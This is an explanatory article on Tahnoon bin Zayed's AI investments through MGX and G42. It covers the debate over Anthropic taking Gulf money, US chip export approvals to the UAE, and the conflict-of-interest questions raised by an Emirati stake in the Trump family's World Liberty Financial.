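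At first this was mostly Abu Dhabi's own money. For MGX Fund I, the emirate relied on outside investors for the first time, as *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reported in June. The fund closed on 1 July at $49 billion, above its $45 billion target, with investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. By then it had invested in 14 companies, according to *MGX raises $49 billion as it scales up AI investment ambitions* (Reddy, 2026). The $49 billion is the amount investors have promised to pay in when MGX asks for it, not the amount MGX has spent. MGX aims to manage more than $100 billion in all.

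Outside investors will eventually want their money back. At the board's third meeting of the year, which Tahnoon chaired in October, the directors discussed using some existing holdings to give investors cash early, according to WAM. They reviewed Anthropic's $65 billion round at a $965 billion valuation and the Databricks round at a $190 billion valuation. They also reviewed MGX's investment in SpaceX, the rocket company that absorbed xAI and then raised about $85.7 billion by listing its shares. The board noted that SpaceX's revenue from renting out computing capacity was growing fast. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for possible listings of their own, which would make it much easier for MGX to sell its stakes.

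### The argument over Anthropic

Of these investments, those in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raise the most awkward question of principle, because the company campaigns against authoritarian uses of AI. In a May 2026 policy paper, it argued that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in the technology. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* objects that Anthropic has sold a stake to such a government. The UAE bans political parties and has no free press, and the US State Department has cited credible reports of disappearances and arbitrary detention there. The article also points to MGX's chairman, whom researchers and journalists have linked to the surveillance of dissidents. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the investment made Anthropic's case against authoritarianism look like a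 cynical policy position.

Anthropic declined to comment, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had explained his reasoning in a 2025 memo to staff that Wired obtained. He admitted that taking Gulf money would enrich "dictators" and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He argued that a company can't operate on the rule that no bad person should ever profit from its success, and that Anthropic would gain a great deal from the capital. He distinguished taking money, which gives a passive shareholder only a financial return, from building large AI computing clusters in the region. Anthropic opposed the clusters because they could give an authoritarian state power over the technology itself.

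Amodei recognized that even if Anthropic refused to give investors formal leverage, the hope of more money in later rounds might still give them "some soft power", as TechRepublic's *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* quotes him. He also worried that the largest investments might come with other demands. MGX, which invested twice in four months, is the kind of repeat investor he had in mind.

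The Intercept acknowledges that MGX's stake is probably small and its influence limited. A billion dollars would have bought about 0.1 per cent of Anthropic at its May valuation. The article gives no example of MGX asking Anthropic to change a policy. The Intercept found internet records suggesting that G42 and MGX had set up staff access to Anthropic's tools, but the records can't show how staff use them.

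The charge of inconsistency is therefore stronger than the charge of influence. Amodei's reasonable distinction between money and computing power answers the worry that Abu Dhabi will control Anthropic's models. But it doesn't address the complaint that Anthropic is making money for an authoritarian government while warning the public about authoritarian AI. In his memo, Amodei dismissed the expected accusations of hypocrisy as a communications problem.

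### What Tahnoon himself says about AI

Tahnoon's published remarks are much less revealing than Amodei's memo. After the October board meeting, Tahnoon, who chairs MGX, wrote on X that the company had reviewed its portfolio and its progress in expanding across AI and advanced technology. He added that the board had discussed priorities for the next phase, with a focus on high-impact investments in the infrastructure and technologies that AI's future will depend on. These remarks show what he wants MGX to buy but don't mention safety, risk or regulation.

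In the same WAM report, Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, MGX's chief executive, used more ambitious language. He said that a shortage of intelligence no longer holds back human progress, and that people's ability to use AI "responsibly" will decide how fast they advance. Tahnoon may agree, but a reader could easily mistake these statements for his because they appear under a headline about him.

His older view that control over technology is a matter of national security gives a better sense of his thinking, and the investments in data centres and AI developers fit it closely. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan*, the official list of his activities, also includes an AI scholarship in his name for undergraduates at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi.

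TIME named Tahnoon one of the 100 most influential people in AI in 2025, citing G42's supercomputers, his dealings with Washington and the planned campus in Abu Dhabi.

His views on risk matter more than those of an ordinary investor, because the AI Council regulates AI in Abu Dhabi as well as promoting it, according to Economy Middle East. The official announcement of the council in 2024 mentioned technological leadership and an economy after oil, but not safety.

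## How did he win access to American AI chips, and what do critics object to?

G42 needs large numbers of advanced AI chips, and the best ones come from Nvidia, an American company. Under US export controls, Nvidia needed a licence from the Commerce Department to sell them to the UAE. Tahnoon had the money and land for a huge data centre, but he couldn't fill it with leading chips without US approval.

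American officials hesitated because of G42's ties to China. The company had built its infrastructure with partners such as Huawei, a Chinese telecoms group that the US government has blacklisted, and it held stakes in Chinese firms. Peng Xiao's past at DarkMatter also worried them, and he had given up his American citizenship. In January 2024 a House of Representatives committee on competition with China found that G42 had extensive ties to companies involved in Chinese surveillance and military research.

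China could obtain American technology through Abu Dhabi even if nobody smuggled chips. A Chinese company could rent time on G42's computers over the internet, or G42's engineers could pass on what they learned from American partners.

Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* makes the most serious allegation, that US intelligence caught G42 providing American technology that helped China improve its missiles. It cites a *Financial Times* report whose headline mentions only "UAE technology". The intelligence is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the technology was American or how much it helped.

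### A choice between Washington and Beijing

Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, demanded that Tahnoon choose a side, and he chose the United States. G42 removed Huawei equipment from its systems and tightened its compliance rules, and Tahnoon agreed to let outsiders check that it was keeping its promises. He spent months persuading American officials, according to NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation from July 2026.

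G42's exit from its Chinese investments was less complete. In 2024 its China fund went to Lunate, which belongs to the IHC group that Tahnoon chairs. The move eased the worry that Chinese partners might get into G42's computers, but it did much less about the worry that Tahnoon himself had money in China and reasons to stay on good terms with Beijing.

In 2023 the CIA sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi to judge whether Tahnoon could be trusted with the chips. Gannon became a go-between and grew close to both Tahnoon and Peng Xiao. When American intelligence found a possible problem with G42's Chinese links, he quietly hinted at it so that the Emiratis could fix it.

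The hints probably solved some problems faster than a formal complaint would have. They also made Gannon's assessment harder to rely on, because a company that knows which of its links the CIA has noticed can cut those and keep the rest. Gannon has since left the agency and still travels to the UAE, where he helps connect American companies with Emirati officials. NDTV reports no wrongdoing by Gannon, but he now works among people who gain from good relations with Tahnoon, whom he once assessed.

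On 15 April 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion partnership with G42 that gave it a stake in the company and included a pledge to wind down G42's investments in China. That July, the House Select Committee on the CCP accepted in its *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024) that the deal could be very good for America, but warned of a "backdoor" to China. The committee asked the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole US government, to study the risk, and wanted the deal to wait until the council had answered.

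Republicans controlled the House at the time, and the Trump family had not yet launched its crypto company. So the security objection to G42 came before the corruption objection, and it didn't start with Trump's opponents.

In January 2025, just before Biden left office, his administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy unlimited chips, countries of concern could buy none, and the middle group, which included the UAE, could buy a limited number. Tahnoon had persuaded the administration to let the UAE buy advanced chips, but not to let it buy as many as it liked.

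### The Trump family's crypto company

Donald Trump and his sons launched World Liberty Financial in September 2024 with the property developer Steve Witkoff and two of Witkoff's sons. After winning the election that November, Trump chose Witkoff as his Middle East envoy. Witkoff then went to the UAE for a crypto conference and met Tahnoon. About a week after the trip, two companies linked to Tahnoon were set up under the name Aryam Investment 1, one in Delaware and one in Abu Dhabi.

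On 16 January 2025 (Invezz, 2026), four days before Trump's inauguration, Aryam agreed to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty for $500 million. Some reports misdate the agreement to 2026, probably because *The Wall Street Journal* first revealed it on 31 January that year.

The price implies that the whole company was worth about $1.02 billion ($500 million divided by 0.49) when it was four months old. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front and the Witkoffs at least $31 million, together 44 per cent of the price. Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board. Another G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser and kept his job at G42.

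Tahnoon visited the White House in March 2025. In May, World Liberty announced that MGX would pay for a $2 billion investment in Binance, the crypto exchange, with USD1, World Liberty's new stablecoin. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer sells for a dollar and promises to buy back for the same price. The issuer invests the money in something safe, such as government debt, and earns the interest for as long as the customer holds the token.

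World Liberty therefore gained the use of $2 billion from the deal, not a $2 billion profit. At a yield of 4 per cent, that money earns $80 million a year, and Bloomberg estimated that about $30 million of it would go to the Trump family. Binance still held more than $2 billion of USD1 in July 2025. If World Liberty shares its profits according to ownership, some of the interest would also go to Aryam, so Tahnoon may have stood to gain personally from MGX's choice of currency.

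The state fund Mubadala was a founding partner of MGX, so Senate Banking Democrats aren't quite right to describe MGX as Tahnoon's own company. If anything, Mubadala's involvement makes the Binance payment look worse from Abu Dhabi's side, because the money was partly public.

### What Washington gave

The table sets the business deals beside American decisions that helped Tahnoon's companies, the UAE or Binance.

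| Date | Business deal | American decision |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | Aryam agrees to buy 49% of World Liberty | |
| 31 March 2025 | | A Treasury-led committee clears G42's investment in the chipmaker Cerebras |
| Early May 2025 | World Liberty announces that MGX will pay Binance in USD1 | |
| 13–15 May 2025 | | Commerce drops Biden's chip caps; Trump visits Abu Dhabi and announces the chip and campus plan |
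| 29 May 2025 | | The financial regulator SEC drops its lawsuit against Binance |
| 22 October 2025 | | Trump pardons Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao |
| 19 November 2025 | | Commerce lets G42 buy 35,000 Nvidia chips |
| 22 January 2026 | MGX acquires 15% of TikTok's US business | |
| 10 July 2026 | | Commerce drops the licence requirement for G42 |

Under the preliminary agreement of May 2025, the UAE could import about 500,000 advanced chips a year for a planned five years, with a fifth of them going to G42. In return the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres.

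In November, six months after the announcement, the Commerce Department approved the first known licence for G42. It covered 35,000 chips, about a third of the company's share for one year.

The department went much further in July 2026. Its rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets the UAE government, G42 and its cloud company Core42 receive any number of advanced chips without a licence. Eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, can do the same for their data centres in the UAE. Other Emirati companies still need a licence unless the department approves them. The rule also gives the UAE easier access to military goods.

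In one sentence of the rule, the department states that it "intends to favorably review" applications to export chips and servers to the UAE when they involve the investment company MGX. It gives general reasons for trusting the UAE but none for singling out MGX. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report, drew attention to the sentence. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule.

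### Did the money buy the chips?

Critics can make a strong circumstantial case. Tahnoon secretly put half a billion dollars into World Liberty, the Trump family's business, when Trump was about to become president and Tahnoon's own company was waiting for his permission to buy chips. Witkoff was both a founder of World Liberty and the president's envoy, and Senators Warren and Murphy call him a chief architect of the deal that helped the UAE get the chips. Senate Banking Democrats say the terms of the World Liberty investment were unusually good for the Trumps, and they count at least ten later decisions that benefited the UAE.

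Some of those ten decisions are better evidence than others. Commerce scrapped Biden's caps for every country in the middle group, and most of those governments had bought no part of World Liberty. The dropped lawsuit and the pardon helped Binance more directly than they helped Tahnoon. The decisions that name his companies are the most suspicious, especially the sentence about MGX.

The White House denies any conflict of interest and says Trump's children manage his assets. Trump also rejected the charge in July 2026, when he defended more than $1 billion in crypto gains (Deese, 2026, *Democrats prepare Trump financial investigations after $2.2 billion disclosure*). He was talking about his crypto business in general, not the Emirati stake.

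His defenders can also explain the chip decisions without the money. Biden's officials had already agreed to let the UAE have chips under strict conditions, and Trump wanted looser export controls and more foreign investment anyway. In November 2025 Commerce allowed Humain, a Saudi company, to buy as many chips as G42. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs export controls, explained the 2026 rule in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). It cited Emirati support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, and a promise to match investment in the UAE with investment in American AI infrastructure.

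The sequence of payments and decisions does not prove an exchange. That would require evidence that an official acted because of the money, such as a message or witness testimony, and nobody has published any. The UAE would probably have received many chips from Trump without the World Liberty deal. It is less clear whether G42 would have received unlimited access or MGX would have received its own sentence.

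The critics have the stronger argument on conflict of interest, though, because a conflict doesn't require an exchange of favors. The president's family took money from a man whose companies needed decisions from the president's government. Having Trump's sons run the business makes little difference, since the family still gains. Even if every official decided on the merits, the public couldn't judge that at the time because the stake stayed secret for a year.

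### Would the chips be safe?

Supporters think the deal pulls the UAE away from China. If Washington had refused, Tahnoon could have bought more from Huawei, and Chinese companies would have built his data centres. Instead, G42 removed its Huawei equipment. G42 will also need new American chips every few years, so Washington can punish bad behaviour by holding back the next generation. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argues that the July rule will make AI more secure (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*), though his company is one of the rule's main beneficiaries.

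Critics fear that G42 could rent its new computing power to Beijing, according to Mattone (2026), *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, in the Italian newspaper *Il Foglio*. An export officer in the UAE can count chips in a warehouse, but knowing who is using them over the internet takes much closer supervision.

The Commerce Department has since moved to close part of this gap. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, companies need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to firms based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The July exemption did not lift controls on how buyers use their chips, so the new requirement should apply to G42 too. The rule will work only if inspectors can identify the real customers, including Chinese firms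 that rent through a middleman.

The war with Iran has shown that data centres in the UAE can be attacked, a danger that received little attention in the argument over China. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the country. In April Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE, the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus, in a video that included a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked.

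### The position in late 2026

The Emiratis are now redesigning the campus. They originally planned a single ten-square-mile site, but will probably spread most of the five gigawatts across the country, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on six unnamed sources. Officials are considering underground buildings, missile interceptors and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviews the details.

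Stargate UAE is a $30 billion, one-gigawatt project, and construction began in 2025. Its first 200 megawatts were still due to start operating in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* in late October. Those 200 megawatts are 4 per cent of the full campus. The large numbers in the 2025 agreement are for chips the UAE may buy, and there is no public count of how many have arrived in Abu Dhabi.

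G42's exemption expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless the department gives notice otherwise. Under the rule, G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again to stay approved. The Federal Register text doesn't define that phrase, which could mean moving the headquarters, setting up an American parent company or selling a majority of the shares.

In July, G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), which relays *The Wall Street Journal*. Selling a minority stake might not be enough, because elsewhere in the same rule the department classes companies by where they are headquartered. There is no public sign yet that G42 has become American. Becoming American to keep its chips may require Tahnoon to give up some control of the company.

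Members of Congress have asked questions but have so far been unable to force answers. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, wrote to World Liberty about the Emirati stake in early 2026. A letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) shows that he also raised it with the federal prosecutor in Delaware. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, testified that he had not discussed the UAE restrictions with World Liberty or the Trump family. According to the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, he did not answer when she asked whether Lutnick had. She and a colleague then asked Lutnick in writing.

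The Democrats won the House on 3 November. Gioino (2026) reported that night, in *‘Lawyer up’*, that Robert Garcia, who will chair the House Oversight Committee, had promised to investigate the Trump family's crypto deals. On 18 November House Oversight Democrats (2026) told Eric Trump, a co-founder of World Liberty, to preserve his records. The notice was one of 12, none of which establishes wrongdoing, according to Stevenson (2026) in *5 high-profile Trump allies facing scrutiny from Democrats*. Once the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, Garcia's committee will be able to subpoena documents and sworn testimony.
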